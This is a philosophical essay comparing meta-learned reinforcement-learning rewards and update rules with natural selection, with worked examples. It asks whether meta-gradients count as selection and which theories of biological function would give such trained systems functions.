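Agents and animals both start without what their predecessors learned, but a new agent has much less to start with. Its θ is random, so an agent with the 2020 reward can't yet find its way to a high-reward square. A capuchin that calls in alarm at one month old has inherited, or very quickly acquired, some behaviour as well as some values. Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that their paper may contribute to a wider tendency to emphasise learning within a lifetime at the expense of abilities that are ready at birth.

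A reward affects behaviour only through learning, so evolved rewards alone can't protect an animal from dangers that kill on the first encounter.

Animals also learn from one another, as well as through their genes and their own trial and error. *Social learning in humans and other animals* lists sheep, rats, cats, monkeys, mice and humans among the species that can learn a fear by watching another animal. A fear can therefore outlive the individual that first learned it. The agents in the 2020 experiments never observed one another, so whatever an agent learned could reach later agents only through its effect on η.

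### Learning within a life

According to Rolls, emotion matters most when an animal acts to obtain a particular outcome. An experimenter can test whether an animal is doing so by letting it eat its fill of the food it has been working for. If the animal is acting to get the food, it stops working immediately, but if its behaviour has become a habit, it carries on. Rolls thinks habits involve much less emotion, because the situation triggers the response without the animal having to represent the reward.

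Most agents in nested systems behave like the habitual animal, because a new reward function would affect their behaviour only after further updates to θ. The 2010 foraging bird differs because it used its reward function to plan each action, so a new reward could have changed its next move. If Rolls is right, planning agents are better candidates for emotion, but his view is contested. Ohman and Mineka, for example, centre their automatic fear module on the amygdala, whereas Rolls argues that damage to it leaves most human emotional feelings almost unchanged.

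### Changes to the inherited layer

An animal's genes stay largely the same throughout its life, but the settings Zheng and colleagues report imply that an agent's reward function in Key-Box, where lives could last 500,000 steps, might have changed several thousand times. The agent ended its life with a different reward function from the one it started with, though how different depends on how far each change moved η. In DiscoRL, the outer loop also changed η during each agent's life.

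All the agents alive at one time (64 in the 2020 experiments) also shared the same η. It is as if one monkey's bad experience with a fruit slightly changed how sweet the fruit tasted to 63 others. Animals of one species have similar genes, but each animal has its own copy, and a change in one animal's genes does not affect the others.

These differences disappear for agents trained after the outer loop has finished. When researchers test a learned reward or rule, η no longer changes, so each new agent keeps what it inherited for its whole life. Such an agent resembles an animal much more closely than the agents that shaped η do, and it has the same history. The results on learned rewards and on DiscoRL's predictions come mainly from these later agents.

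### How far credit reaches

Natural selection responds to whatever affects an animal's reproduction, however late the effect comes. If a young monkey learns to fear snakes and this saves it from a bite ten years later, the benefit counts in full. Effects after the animal's death matter too, because its offspring also have to survive and reproduce.

In Random ABC, the outer loop traced the influence of η through five updates, which covered only 20 steps of a life that could last 500. In Key-Box, five updates covered 80 steps, less than one full-length episode. The lifetime value function credits an action for later benefits. But if an intrinsic reward changes θ in a way that makes no difference for a hundred updates and then helps the agent, the outer loop does not credit the reward for that help. Natural selection can therefore preserve an early reward that helps only later in life more easily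 than these systems can, though the difference is one of degree.

### The number and variety of lives

One can estimate from the 2020 settings how many lives contributed to each learned reward. In Random ABC, 200,000 changes to η, with 64 agents living in parallel, required at least half a million lives. In Key-Box, where lives were much longer, the minimum was about 2,000. A similar estimate puts the 34 billion steps used to discover DiscoRL's best Atari rule at between 170 and 1,700 lives. These numbers are all far smaller than the number of lives in the evolutionary history of any animal species.

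The lives were also much less varied than those of animals. Each 2020 reward came from lives in a single small world, while DiscoRL's rule came from many different games.

Animals often change their surroundings, whereas agents usually face a world that other agents have not altered. Hamidi and Deacon describe how organisms modify their environment, so that the two evolve together. Predators, prey and rivals also evolve in response to one another. Lee and colleagues came closest to this when they trained opponents to exploit their learned rule for repeated games, although they set up that contest themselves.

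### What the outer loop optimises

Selection in biology depends on reproduction, while selection in the nested systems depends on a score that someone chose. Singh and colleagues call their food count a surrogate for reproductive success and say they could just as well have counted procreation events. That would have relabelled the event without changing the process, since the researchers would still have decided which reward function to keep.

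Hamidi and Deacon argue that there is a deeper difference, because evolution does not aim at any objective. On their account, organisms need only survive long enough to reproduce, and this criterion can produce eyes, wings and ears without optimising any of them as a separate goal. This probably understates how much competition matters, since animals that reach adulthood still differ in how many offspring they leave, and the evolutionary accounts of emotion depend on such differences. But evolution does differ from training on a game score in that nobody had to decide what would count as success.

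The score also affects learning within a lifetime more directly than reproductive success does. Both the 2020 reward network and DiscoRL's meta-network take the score as an input, but an animal gets no running total of its descendants and has to depend on proxies such as sweetness, pain or, in Cosmides and Tooby's example of incest, disgust.

### A reward that adapts within a life

The 2020 reward network's memory makes it harder to separate what an agent inherits from what it learns, because the reward for visiting A can change within a life even when η is fixed. A homeostatic reward also changes with the animal's state, but the network's memory stores facts about the world, such as which object is worth more. In Rolls's account, an animal learns such facts itself, by associating objects with primary reinforcers.

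Zheng and colleagues suggest viewing their whole system as a version of RL², the method that passes on a policy with a memory. On this view, θ is another form of memory, and updating it by gradient steps is one way of remembering. The difference between the reward network and the policy is then weak evidence of which is inherited.

A better test is whether something survives the agent's death. η does but the network's memory doesn't, so the memory belongs with learning even though it is part of the reward function. The same is true of the longer-term memory in DiscoRL's meta-network. This test separates the layers cleanly once η has stopped changing, but not during the outer training, because an agent's own experiences then help to change η while the agent is still learning from it.

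### Where the match holds and what engineers could change

The table leaves out rewards learned within a single life, since they involve no inheritance to compare.

| Feature | Animals | Rewards learned over many lives | Learned update rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fate of what an individual learns | Lost at death, unless others copy it | Lost at the reset | Lost at the reset | Match, apart from copying |
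| Starting point | Body, reflexes and some behaviour in place | Random θ | Random θ | Partial match |
| What is inherited | Values, readiness to learn, some behaviour | What to value | How to learn | Partial match |
| Inherited layer during life | Largely fixed | Changes in training, fixed afterwards | Changes in training, fixed afterwards | Mismatch in training, match afterwards |
| Variation between individuals | Each has its own genes | All share η | All share η | Mismatch |
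| Learning within a life | Goal-directed and habitual | Mostly habit-like | Mostly habit-like | Partial match |
| Reach of credit | Whole life and offspring | Five updates, plus a forecast of the rest of life | 20 updates in DiscoRL, plus a forecast of later score | Partial match |
| Lives and worlds | Vast numbers, in worlds that also evolve | Thousands or more, in one small world | Hundreds or more, in many games | Partial match |
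| Outer criterion | Reproduction | A chosen score | A chosen score | Mismatch |

Engineers could remove many of these differences by keeping η fixed throughout each life and judging it by the whole life, as Singh and colleagues did in their exhaustive search. However, waiting until the end of a long life to change η would greatly slow the training of a large network. Lee and colleagues scored their learned rule over whole lifetimes, but those lifetimes were short.

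Variation between individuals is also possible. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a system that evolves a population of loss functions, which are formulas whose values an agent's updates try to reduce, so different candidates exist at the same time. It is hard to say how much such a change would reduce performance, because researchers have mostly studied one approach at a time. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a severe lack of comparisons between ways of learning these algorithms.

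Agents could inherit starting parameters as well as a reward, which would give them some behaviour from birth. Zheng and colleagues recommend storing knowledge in more than one place. Agents could also plan with their rewards, as the foraging bird did, and learn by watching one another. An engineer could stop the score from reaching the reward network. The four-need reward that Metoyer evolved already works without the score, since it responds only to events such as picking something up.

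The outer criterion is the hardest to change. Hamidi and Deacon describe evolutionary algorithms that replace the score with a minimal criterion for survival, and in some of them the environments evolve alongside the agents. Adding a limit on resources improved the solutions these algorithms found. But an engineer still writes the criterion, and nothing happens to the hardware if the program fails to meet it. Hamidi and Deacon argue that an account of agency has to start from living things that use energy and materials to keep themselves from breaking down. A simulated energy level can imitate that condition, but a machine would actually face it only if it had to find its own power and build its own successors.

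## Is a meta-gradient a form of selection?

The liberal version of the history requirement is met as long as some process kept a state because of what the state did. Exhaustive search seems to qualify, since it tries many reward functions and keeps the best. Most of the larger systems instead change η by following a meta-gradient. It is less obvious that this keeps anything, and whether it counts as selection depends on what selection requires.

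### What selection requires

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, so parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do the same. While all three conditions hold, the population evolves. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes this summary as perhaps the most commonly cited.

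Lewontin stresses how little this assumes. Offspring can resemble their parents because of genes, culture or anything else. Resources need not be scarce, since two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster. The individuals need not be organisms. Lewontin reports experiments in which RNA molecules evolved in a test tube with an enzyme that copies them. When the mixture contained a chemical that interfered with copying, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a mutant type every 2.0 minutes. Starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber the original by more than 1,000 to 1 after 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so neither had an advantage.

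Philosophers disagree about the conditions for selection. *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes Lewontin in 1985 calling his conditions necessary as well as sufficient, whereas *Increasingly Radical Claims about Heredity and Fitness* (2022) argues that selection does not require heredity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, some authors also use "natural selection" for a whole cycle of Darwin's process, and others for one contributor to it.

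In *A general account of selection*, Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) looked for a definition of selection that covers biological evolution, the immune system and operant learning (learning from the consequences of one's own behaviour). Their account consists of replication, variation and interaction with the environment. Replication has to alternate with interaction, so that the environment affects which changes get passed on. They describe all three kinds of selection as "incredibly wasteful and inefficient", and think this waste is the main reason they can produce anything complex or new.

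These accounts share a core. Selection needs variants that exist, differences in how they fare, and retention of some variants because of those differences.

### Testing one meta-gradient step

When Zheng and colleagues trained their learned rewards, the agents running at the same time differed in θ, and some did better than others. But the algorithm eventually reset all of them, and successful agents left no more copies of themselves than unsuccessful ones. The agents all shared one η, so the part that later agents would inherit did not vary among them. Garson's conditions for a population may exclude a single η for a similar reason.

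The algorithm never compares the successive values of the reward parameters η, though one could count them as variants that existed one after another. Each new η replaces the old one whether or not agents do better under it, and if a noisy estimate makes the reward worse, the worse reward stays until later steps correct it. Under selection, a variant persists because it has fared well, whereas a meta-gradient step calculates which change should help and then makes it.

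A meta-gradient comes closer to meeting the retention condition. The derivative depends on what agents did and how they scored, so each step tends to strengthen the features of η that led agents to actions that scored well. After many steps, η has its features largely because of their past effects on agents' scores, which is much of what people want from an explanation by selection. The process still lacks a rival, because the derivative only estimates how agents would have done under a slightly different η, and no agent acts under that η before the step is taken.

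Researchers can add selection afterwards by saving η at several points in training, testing new agents under each version and publishing the best one. This selects among real variants, though perhaps only a few.

Some natural processes reach better states without selection. In the LessWrong post *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked why people compare gradient descent with evolution and not with the learning methods that evolution produced. One reply suggested the swimming of the bacterium *E. coli* as a better comparison. The bacterium alternates between swimming roughly straight and tumbling at random. It swims straight more when its surroundings are more attractive, and this is enough to take it towards food. The sequence of η values is like the bacterium's path, which passes through many positions and ends at a good one, although the positions do not compete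 or leave copies.

CuriousApe11's objection applies less well to meta-gradients. Ordinary gradient steps change θ, as learning does, whereas a meta-gradient changes the reward or the learning rule, which evolution shapes in animals. The outer loop therefore changes the right kind of thing, whether or not its method counts as selection.

### The two-action agent, by trial

The one-parameter agent shows how far the two methods agree. It chooses between action A, which earns a point, and action B, which earns nothing. It learns from an intrinsic reward of η for choosing A. At η = 0.5, the meta-gradient was about 0.0623, which raised η to 0.562.

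Selection can work on the same problem. Two new agents both start at θ = 0, one with a reward of η = 0.4 and the other with η = 0.6, and each takes one inner step.

| η | θ′ after one step | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.5250 |
| 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.5374 |

The agent with η = 0.6 does better, so we keep 0.6 and discard 0.4. The two success rates differ by 0.01245, and dividing by the difference of 0.2 in η gives a slope of about 0.0623, the same as the meta-gradient. They match because a derivative is the value this slope approaches as the two values of η get closer together.

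Both methods move in the same direction but end at different values. Selection has to choose one of the candidates, so it ends at 0.6 however steep the slope is. The gradient step ends at 0.562, a value no agent has yet been run with.

They also differ in how much experience they need. The table gives exact probabilities, but a real agent either chooses A or doesn't. If we test each candidate on one agent, which makes one choice after learning, the better candidate wins about 25.5 per cent of the time, loses about 24.3 per cent of the time, and otherwise ties. To pick the better candidate 95 per cent of the time, we would need to test each one on roughly 8,700 agents.

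The meta-gradient uses more information from each choice than selection does. If the agent chooses A, the estimate is the reward of 1, times 0.469 for how θ affects that choice, times 0.25 for how η affects θ, which comes to about 0.117. If it chooses B, the estimate is zero. The average is 0.0623, and no single estimate in this example has the wrong sign, though some would if B had a positive reward. The method needs fewer lives because it uses the formula by which the agent learns, whereas selection uses only the results. Some of the waste that Hull and colleagues describe comes from working without such a formula.

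### How a population follows a gradient

A larger population strengthens the case for treating a meta-gradient as a kind of selection. Suppose half the population has η = 0.4, half has η = 0.6, and each individual leaves offspring in proportion to its success rate. The average η rises from 0.5 in the first generation to about 0.5012 in the next, because the 0.6 group leaves slightly more offspring.

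Quantitative genetics, the study of traits that vary by degree, has a general formula for this, known as Lande's equation:

change in average trait = V × (slope of average fitness) / (average fitness).

V is the heritable variance, which measures how widely the population is spread. Here V is 0.01, the slope is 0.0623 and the average fitness is 0.5312, so the formula gives a change of about 0.0012, as the direct count did. The equation assumes a bell-shaped distribution, but it works for these two groups because the slope hardly changes between them.

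This is a gradient step. The average trait moves in the direction in which fitness rises fastest from its current position, and V divided by average fitness acts as the step size. Biologists readily say that such a population has evolved by selection. So the fact that η follows a gradient is no evidence that selection did not shape it.

But Lande's equation also includes V, the variation in the population, which a meta-gradient does not need. If every individual had η = 0.5, V would be zero and the average would not move, however steep the slope. A meta-gradient step moves η from 0.5 without any such variation. So Lande's equation shows that selection on a varied population looks like following a gradient, but it gives no reason to think that everything that follows a gradient is selection. In this example, the meta-gradient also moved η about 53 times as far in one update as selection moved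 the average in one generation.

One parent with mutant offspring gives a similar result. Suppose we change every number in a reward network by a tiny random amount, keep the mutant if agents do better under it, and otherwise go back to the parent. In a network with thousands of parameters, most of each mutation neither helps nor hurts. Averaged over many runs, these neutral changes cancel out and the remaining change follows the gradient, though a single run wanders around that average path. The agreement also depends on mutations being small enough that fitness changes at a steady rate between parent and mutant.

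Evolution strategies, a common way of training learning rules, combine the two ideas. As Goldie and colleagues describe them, these methods run a set of copies of a network, each with random changes to its parameters, and use the scores to calculate one step for the original:

step direction = (1/σ) × average of [ε × F(η + σε)].

Here ε is the random change given to a copy, σ sets its size, and F is the score. With σ = 0.1 and the two changes ε = −1 and ε = +1, the copies are the earlier rivals, 0.4 and 0.6, and the formula again gives 0.0623. The copies differ in value and score, but the method discards both and moves η to 0.562, a value neither had. So evolution strategies meet the conditions on variation and fitness differences but fail the retention condition if it is read strictly. Pappalardo trained rewards, and Lee trained rules for games, by similar methods that tried random variations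 and then adjusted a single network.

### What the rival's life adds

When the derivative and the trial agree, they produce the same η, so nobody could tell from η which process produced it. The missing rival matters when the derivative is wrong. The derivative is often slightly wrong in the large systems, because they trace the influence of η through only a few updates.

In the example with two inner steps, the full meta-gradient was about 0.122, but cutting the chain after one step gave 0.061. If we run agents with η = 0.4 and η = 0.6 through both steps, they choose A with probabilities of 0.5498 and 0.5742, a slope of 0.122. The trial captures the whole effect without calculus because the agents went through both steps.

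A truncated derivative that is half the true slope still has the right sign. Over a longer life, though, a truncated derivative could favour a feature of η under which agents do worse overall. The feature would then be in η because of an error in the calculation, and it would be hard to say it was there because of the good it did. Selection can also favour a poor variant that gets lucky, but luck tends to even out over many lives, and the bias from truncation doesn't. Goldie and colleagues point out this bias and cite an earlier study by Jackson and colleagues (2024), which found that evolution often produces better algorithms than meta-gradients do.

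The derivative also describes only the immediate surroundings of the current η. If a very different reward would work much better but everything in between works worse, the meta-gradient will lead away from it. A run holds one η at a time and revises it in small steps, so it can't develop an unusual but promising alternative alongside the current best. Hamidi and Deacon describe evolutionary methods designed to do this, called quality-diversity algorithms. These keep an archive of different solutions and let each compete only with others in its own niche, so a new kind of solution has time to improve without losing to a well-developed old one.

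This is a serious limitation for anyone who hopes that meta-gradients will invent new kinds of learning, but it counts for less against the claim that η has the right sort of history. A process that finds only nearby improvements may still keep them because of what they do, and natural selection also often works by small modifications.

### Lamarck's view and Darwin's

Hamidi and Deacon offer a more basic reason to separate gradients from selection. They compare Lamarck's and Darwin's views of how organisms come to fit their surroundings. On Lamarck's view, which they call "more akin to a gradient-based method driven by objectives", changes arise in the direction in which they are needed. Darwin saw that random variation is enough if something then sorts the variants. Hamidi and Deacon discuss gradient methods in general, but their comparison fits meta-gradients well.

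Under selection, solutions exist before they meet the problem. The standard example is the immune system, where the cells that recognise an invader exist before it arrives. Under instruction, the problem shapes the solution, as if the invader shaped the cells to fit it. A meta-gradient looks like instruction, since a change to η does not exist until the agents' scores have determined it.

The comparison with Lamarck holds only for where changes come from, however. Lamarck also thought that offspring inherit what their parents acquire during life, but what an agent acquires is in θ, which is lost at the reset. Hamidi and Deacon do not treat Lamarck's kind of process as second-rate. They write that molecular biology has vindicated both mechanisms as ways for organisms to adapt across generations, and they expect both to operate within a single life.

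So the label "selection" does not settle much about emotion. On Lewontin's account and on Hull's, a meta-gradient is not selection, because it involves neither variants nor differential copying. But like selection, it yields products that exist largely because of what earlier versions of them did.

Hamidi and Deacon draw a different distinction, claiming that evolution pursues no objective. They group older evolutionary algorithms with gradient methods because both optimise a score. An outer loop can therefore try real variants and still differ from natural selection in having a target.

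### Outer loops that run real rivals

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* describes a system in which each individual is a learning rule written as a program. A large language model, GPT-5.2 or Claude 4.5 Opus, produces offspring by rewriting one part of a parent program or combining two parents. The system favours parents with high scores. For the second parent, it also favours programs whose text differs from the first, since combining near-copies would produce nothing new.

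To score a program, the researchers train agents with it from scratch on five tasks, five times each, and average the best results. Only this score affects which programs survive. A new program enters its group, or island, only if it scores at least as well as the group's average, and it then replaces one of the worst members. A generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors, and each run lasted ten generations.

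This meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. The programs differ, they leave different numbers of descendants, and the descendants resemble their parents. A language model trained on a large body of human writing proposes the changes, so the variation is not random, but Lewontin's conditions don't restrict the source of variation.

The search excluded the usual building blocks, such as actor-critic methods and bootstrapping, to encourage something new. The best two rules plan a few steps ahead with a learned model of the world and train the policy from those plans. After a further search over each rule's settings, they scored 248 and 220 on Swimmer, a simulated swimming body, where the best standard method scored 95. On the two-legged Walker2d they scored 1,604 and 1,298, and the best standard method scored 4,595. The comparison uses each agent's best moment in training, and performance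 often fell again before the end. The researchers regard the rules as new combinations of known mechanisms.

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, went further and removed the score used to rank agents. Their agents live together in a walled two-dimensional space where food keeps reappearing. Eating adds to an agent's energy, while moving and staying alive use it up. At every step an agent may die, which becomes more likely as it ages or its energy falls, or have a child, which becomes more likely as its energy rises. A parent gives its child 40 per cent of its energy and a slightly altered copy of its reward function, and the child's policy starts random.

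The reward function has two evolving numbers, a weight for eating and a weight for the effort of moving. Mutations are usually around 0.02, but about one newborn in 80 gets a change of more than 1 in a given weight. Mutation can therefore make large jumps, unlike a meta-gradient. Each agent has its own weights, which stay fixed for life. These two features remove two of the differences between nested training and animal inheritance.

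Kanagawa and Doya started with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero and ran the simulation for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. In all five runs, the weight for eating became positive in almost every agent, usually above 4. When they simulated mutation without births or deaths, the weights drifted towards all four corners of the possible range. So selection, not mutation alone, made food rewarding.

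The weight for movement was less predictable. It became slightly negative in three runs, like mild fatigue, and strongly positive in the other two. Rewarding movement wastes energy, but Kanagawa and Doya suspect it gets newborn agents moving before they have found any food. When the food supply moved from corner to corner, the weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

When the same food supply was spread over a smaller space, the average agent lived for about 121,000 steps, compared with 6,300 in the standard space, and the reward weights hardly evolved. Agents could survive with almost any reward, so differences in reward had little effect on reproduction. Lewontin's second condition predicts this. A meta-gradient would also stall if η made no difference to the score, but here evolution stalled because of the agents' living conditions, which nobody had turned into a score.

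Some of the simulated worlds also had poisonous food, which drained energy. A stable negative weight for poison would have been a simple inherited aversion, but the weights for poison and for poor food were less stable than the weight for ordinary food. The system is also still partly designed, because Kanagawa and Doya wrote the rules for birth and death and tuned them so that the population would not die out.

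| Outer loop | Do rivals live? | What decides the outcome? | Do the successful rivals persist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-gradient | No | Derivative of a chosen score | There are none |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | Chosen score | No, their scores only set the next step |
| Evolution of programs | Yes | Chosen score | Yes |
| Simulated birth and death | Yes | Energy, age and chance | Yes, through offspring |

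Goldie and colleagues compared ways of learning reinforcement learning algorithms, but their study doesn't show whether selection works better than meta-gradients. They used meta-gradients only for Learned Policy Gradient and evolution strategies for the other networks they trained, and they generally ran the outer training once for each algorithm. They found a trade-off between methods that keep whole candidates and methods that adjust a network. For one simple component, programs proposed by a language model did worst in the environments used for the search and best in new ones, probably because they stayed close to the hand-designed rule the search started from. Such a search tests tens of programs, whereas an earlier evolutionary search without a language model tested 30,000 in a single run. But a language model needs a good program to start from, and it failed badly on an optimiser with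 20 inputs, for which many of the proposed programs did not run.

Adjusting a neural network was the only approach that handled many inputs and long training. Learned Policy Gradient has around 200,000 parameters, while Kanagawa and Doya evolved two or three. For now, most outer loops that can shape a large reward function or learning rule never keep a variant they have tried.

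## Which accounts of function would accept a training history?

On some theories of function, the products of an outer loop have no function if the loop never keeps a variant it has tried, while on others this hardly matters. The theories agree that a trait's function depends on what the trait, or earlier copies of it, did in the past, but they disagree about how that past must have led to the trait's presence now. The answer can also differ between the three things that nested training produces: a learned reward function, a learned update rule, and whatever one agent learns before its reset, such as the forager's warning signal.

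### Functions that require copies

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the traditional theory, on which functions belong to things that form lineages. Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, quotes Artiga's version. A trait T has the function F if F is an effect of T and four conditions hold. The first three, which are close to Lewontin's, are heredity, variation in whether individuals have a T that does F, and greater reproductive success for those that do. The fourth is that F helped to cause that success, which rules out side effects such as the heart's thumping noise.

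Kanagawa and Doya's simulated population meets all four conditions. The positive weight for eating presumably spread because it led agents to eat more, so its function is to get agents to eat. The update rules that a language model rewrote and an evolutionary search sorted also meet the conditions.

The reward η that Zheng and colleagues trained by meta-gradient has no function on accounts that require selection between competing variants. Every new agent received a copy of η, but no version of η spread at the expense of another. DiscoRL's update rule fails for the same reason. If a researcher saved five versions of η and passed only the best to later agents, that version would be copied more than its rivals. But this selection could give functions only to the features that made the chosen version better than the other four, and five snapshots of one run probably share most of their features.

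What a single agent learns is the clearest example of something without this kind of function, because the agent's parameters disappear at the reset and leave no copies. The forager's warning signal therefore has no such function, however well it works.

### Functions that pass from producer to product

Taken alone, this theory would also deny functions to much of what animals learn, a common objection to Millikan. She answers that some things inherit a function from whatever produced them. Roloff defends this part of her theory in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*.

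A chameleon's skin has a mechanism that rearranges its pigments. Suppose the mechanism's function is to match the skin to the background, whatever its colour. When the chameleon sits on a green leaf, the mechanism is supposed to produce green. The resulting pattern may be entirely new, with no earlier copies that selection favoured. It still has the function of hiding the chameleon from predators, because the mechanism hides the chameleon by making the pattern.

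Bees show the same thing in more steps. The mechanism behind a bee's dance is supposed to bring in nectar by producing a dance that corresponds to the nectar's position and so makes other bees fly there. A particular dance might have the function of sending bees south-east, even if no bee has danced it before. In general, a product inherits the functions that its producer performs by making it, as long as the producer made it in roughly the normal way. Millikan calls these derived functions. Roloff thinks that human concepts have them too. If we have a mechanism that evolved to form a concept of whatever we have just come across, a person's new concept of democracy has the function of collecting information about democracies, although democracy played no part in human evolution.

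A learned state can inherit a function only from a producer that already has one. The evolved reward in Kanagawa and Doya's population has a function. It gets an agent to eat by instilling habits of approaching food, so those habits inherit the function of getting food. In the meta-gradient systems, η has no function from copying, so an agent's learned states cannot inherit one from it.

The chain could start further back, however. An engineer's ability to plan presumably evolved, and its function is relational, like the chameleon's, since a plan is supposed to bring about whatever the planner aims at. The training program comes from such a plan, η comes from the program, and the agent's learned states come from η and the agent's experience. If functions pass down this whole chain, everything in a trained system has one. A theory that began by limiting functions to lineages would then assign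 them to nearly everything engineers make, but what these things are supposed to do would depend on what the engineers wanted.

### Functions that require a population

Garson also assigns functions to traits that have only outlasted their rivals. He relies on his conditions for what counts as a population to exclude rocks on a beach, and he has had to revise those conditions several times.

Garson at first required only that members of a population affect one another's chances of survival. Rocks scattered on a beach don't meet this condition, since each erodes at its own rate. Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile do, because the waves grind them together. Garson then required each member to interact with many others and not just its neighbours, and critics answered with rocks that smash into one another as they roll down a mountain, or that spend a long time in a rock tumbler. These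 cases matter because biologists don't think that a rock has failed at anything when it crumbles, so a definition that gives rocks functions has probably picked out the wrong thing.

The philosopher Peter Schulte proposed competition as the missing requirement. A mouse that beats another to a food pellet benefits itself and harms its rival by the same act, whereas a hard rock gains nothing by grinding down a soft one. In his 2024 reply, Garson accepts most of this, but he objects that an animal that fouls a pool while drinking would count as competing with the others that drink there. He also sees no reason to exclude cooperation. He therefore redefines a population as a group of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects because, by using common resources, each helps or hinders the others' use of them.

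The reply does not discuss trained networks, so one has to extrapolate. Kanagawa and Doya's agents eat from the same food supply and are clearly a population. The evolved programs, which compete for a limited number of places on each island, are clearly a population too.

The 64 agents that learned under one shared η are harder to classify. Each lived in its own copy of the grid world, so none ate another's food, but they did influence one another through η. If we count η as a common resource, they form a population of a sort, because Garson allows members to help as well as hinder one another. Even so, this population produces no functions, because that would require some agents to last longer or leave more copies by using η well, and none did.

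The parameters inside a network are a better candidate. Suppose two connections both carry a signal that reliably comes before a reward of 1, and the network's prediction is the sum of their strengths. Each training step strengthens both by the same amount, in proportion to the remaining error. If both start at 0, each ends at 0.5. If the first starts at 0.9 and the second at 0, the error is only 0.1, so they end at 0.95 and 0.05. The first connection's initial strength has removed most of the error that would have strengthened the second, which looks a good deal like using up a common resource.

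Neither connection disappears, though, so they compete without either outlasting the other. The parallel with neurons would be nearly complete if an engineer then deleted the weakest connections, a step called pruning. The second connection would go and the first would stay because of what each had done. But the nested training described so far does not include pruning. A stored number also may not be the sort of individual that can persist. Brinz (2025), in *Can Artificial Neurons Perform the Functions of Biological Neurons?*, notes that people use "artificial neuron" both for digital hardware that runs a network and for neuromorphic devices, and the comparison with living neurons may suit one better than the other.

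An agent's tendencies to act are a clearer case. The probabilities of its actions always sum to 1, so an increase in one lowers the combined probability of the others. This closely resembles the way the infant's piercing cry displaces its soft one, so the forager's habit of turning away from harmful objects probably has a function on this account. Whether the internal signal behind the habit also has one depends on whether signals in a network compete as the connections do.

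### When inherited and learned functions conflict

On Garson's account, evolution and learning can give one thing opposite functions. The brain's reward system may have evolved to pursue food and sex, and then acquired through drug use the function of pursuing cocaine instead. Some philosophers see this as a flaw in the theory, but Garson considers it an interesting result. He adds that the traditional theory has similar conflicts, because selection can act on groups as well as individuals.

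Garson and his co-author David Papineau think that in the drug case the reinforced neurons get a new function without inheriting one, because the drug releases dopamine whether or not anything good has happened. Roloff replies that inheritance requires only a roughly normal process of production, since otherwise false beliefs would have no functions either. He thinks the conditioning mechanism is intact but its surroundings are wrong, as when a coffee machine has no coffee in it.

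Metoyer's four-need reward failed in a similar way when the agents gained an action that reset every need to zero. On Garson's account, a learned habit of using that action could have the function of resetting the needs, which it would perform perfectly. If the habit inherited its function from a reward that the search had chosen for getting agents to complete tasks, it would be failing, although the fault would lie in an environment that the search never included. The two accounts differ on whether anything has gone wrong, so a theorist who requires a history because it makes malfunction possible for emotions would have to choose between them.

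### States that learning recruits

The philosopher Fred Dretske was interested in how an internal state comes to mean something and to guide behaviour because of what it means. His account needs no population. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out three conditions:

1. Internal states of type R correlate with some feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in an R state.
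3. It learns this partly because R states correlate with that feature.

When a bird learns to eat red pellets, for example, a state of its visual system already correlates with them. Because the pellets taste good, learning connects that state to pecking, which it would not have done if the state had correlated with something else. Learning has therefore recruited the state as an indicator of red pellets.

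The forager's warning signal could pass this test. It rises near harmful objects, the forager has learned to turn away when it rises, and training presumably built that link because the signal predicted harm well. DiscoRL's predictions y and z do worse because the policy does not take them as input, so no action depends on them directly.

Dretske requires learning and does not accept evolution or design as substitutes. A thermostat has an internal state that tracks the temperature and switches on the heating, and a plant called the scarlet gilia changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer, but he counts neither as an agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why the origin of the link between internal state and behaviour should matter. Butlin suggests that learning gives a system some independence from what its designers knew, though he admits that a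 full defence needs more.

Dretske's verdict on inherited items depends on how we classify the outer loop. For the agent, a learned reward function is fixed equipment, like the thermostat's switch. But we could treat the reward network as the learner. Its memory must somehow register whether the agent has already tried object A, and the outer loop linked that memory to a reward for trying C next. The memory state meets Dretske's requirement if the outer loop is a kind of learning, but not if it is a kind of evolution. So the more closely nested training resembles natural selection, the better its products fit Millikan's account and the worse they fit Dretske's.

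The same applies to the update rule. Luo's experiments suggest that the outer loop may have led DiscoRL to use its longer-term memory because that memory indicated how large the rewards were.

### Functions without goals

Dretske thought that artificial intelligence in the full sense was impossible, because he believed that nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske knew about neural networks that learn. Butlin thinks Dretske's three conditions are too easy for machines to meet, and compares two systems to show this.

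AlexNet learned to sort images into 1,000 categories by supervised learning. For each training image, engineers gave it the correct label and adjusted its weights to make that label more likely. Some internal pattern came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and came to cause the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. DQN, which learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, does seem to be pursuing something. It receives the change in score but not the correct action, and its actions determine what it sees next. To score well, it has to learn actions that gain no points immediately but lead to places where it can gain more.

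Butlin concludes that a system has goals only if its learning process uses information about how its outputs affect its later inputs in a way that promotes some form of feedback over whole episodes. Functions require less. A feature of a system has a function if selection or learning stabilised the feature because of an effect it had. AlexNet's panda pattern therefore has a function, although AlexNet has no goals.

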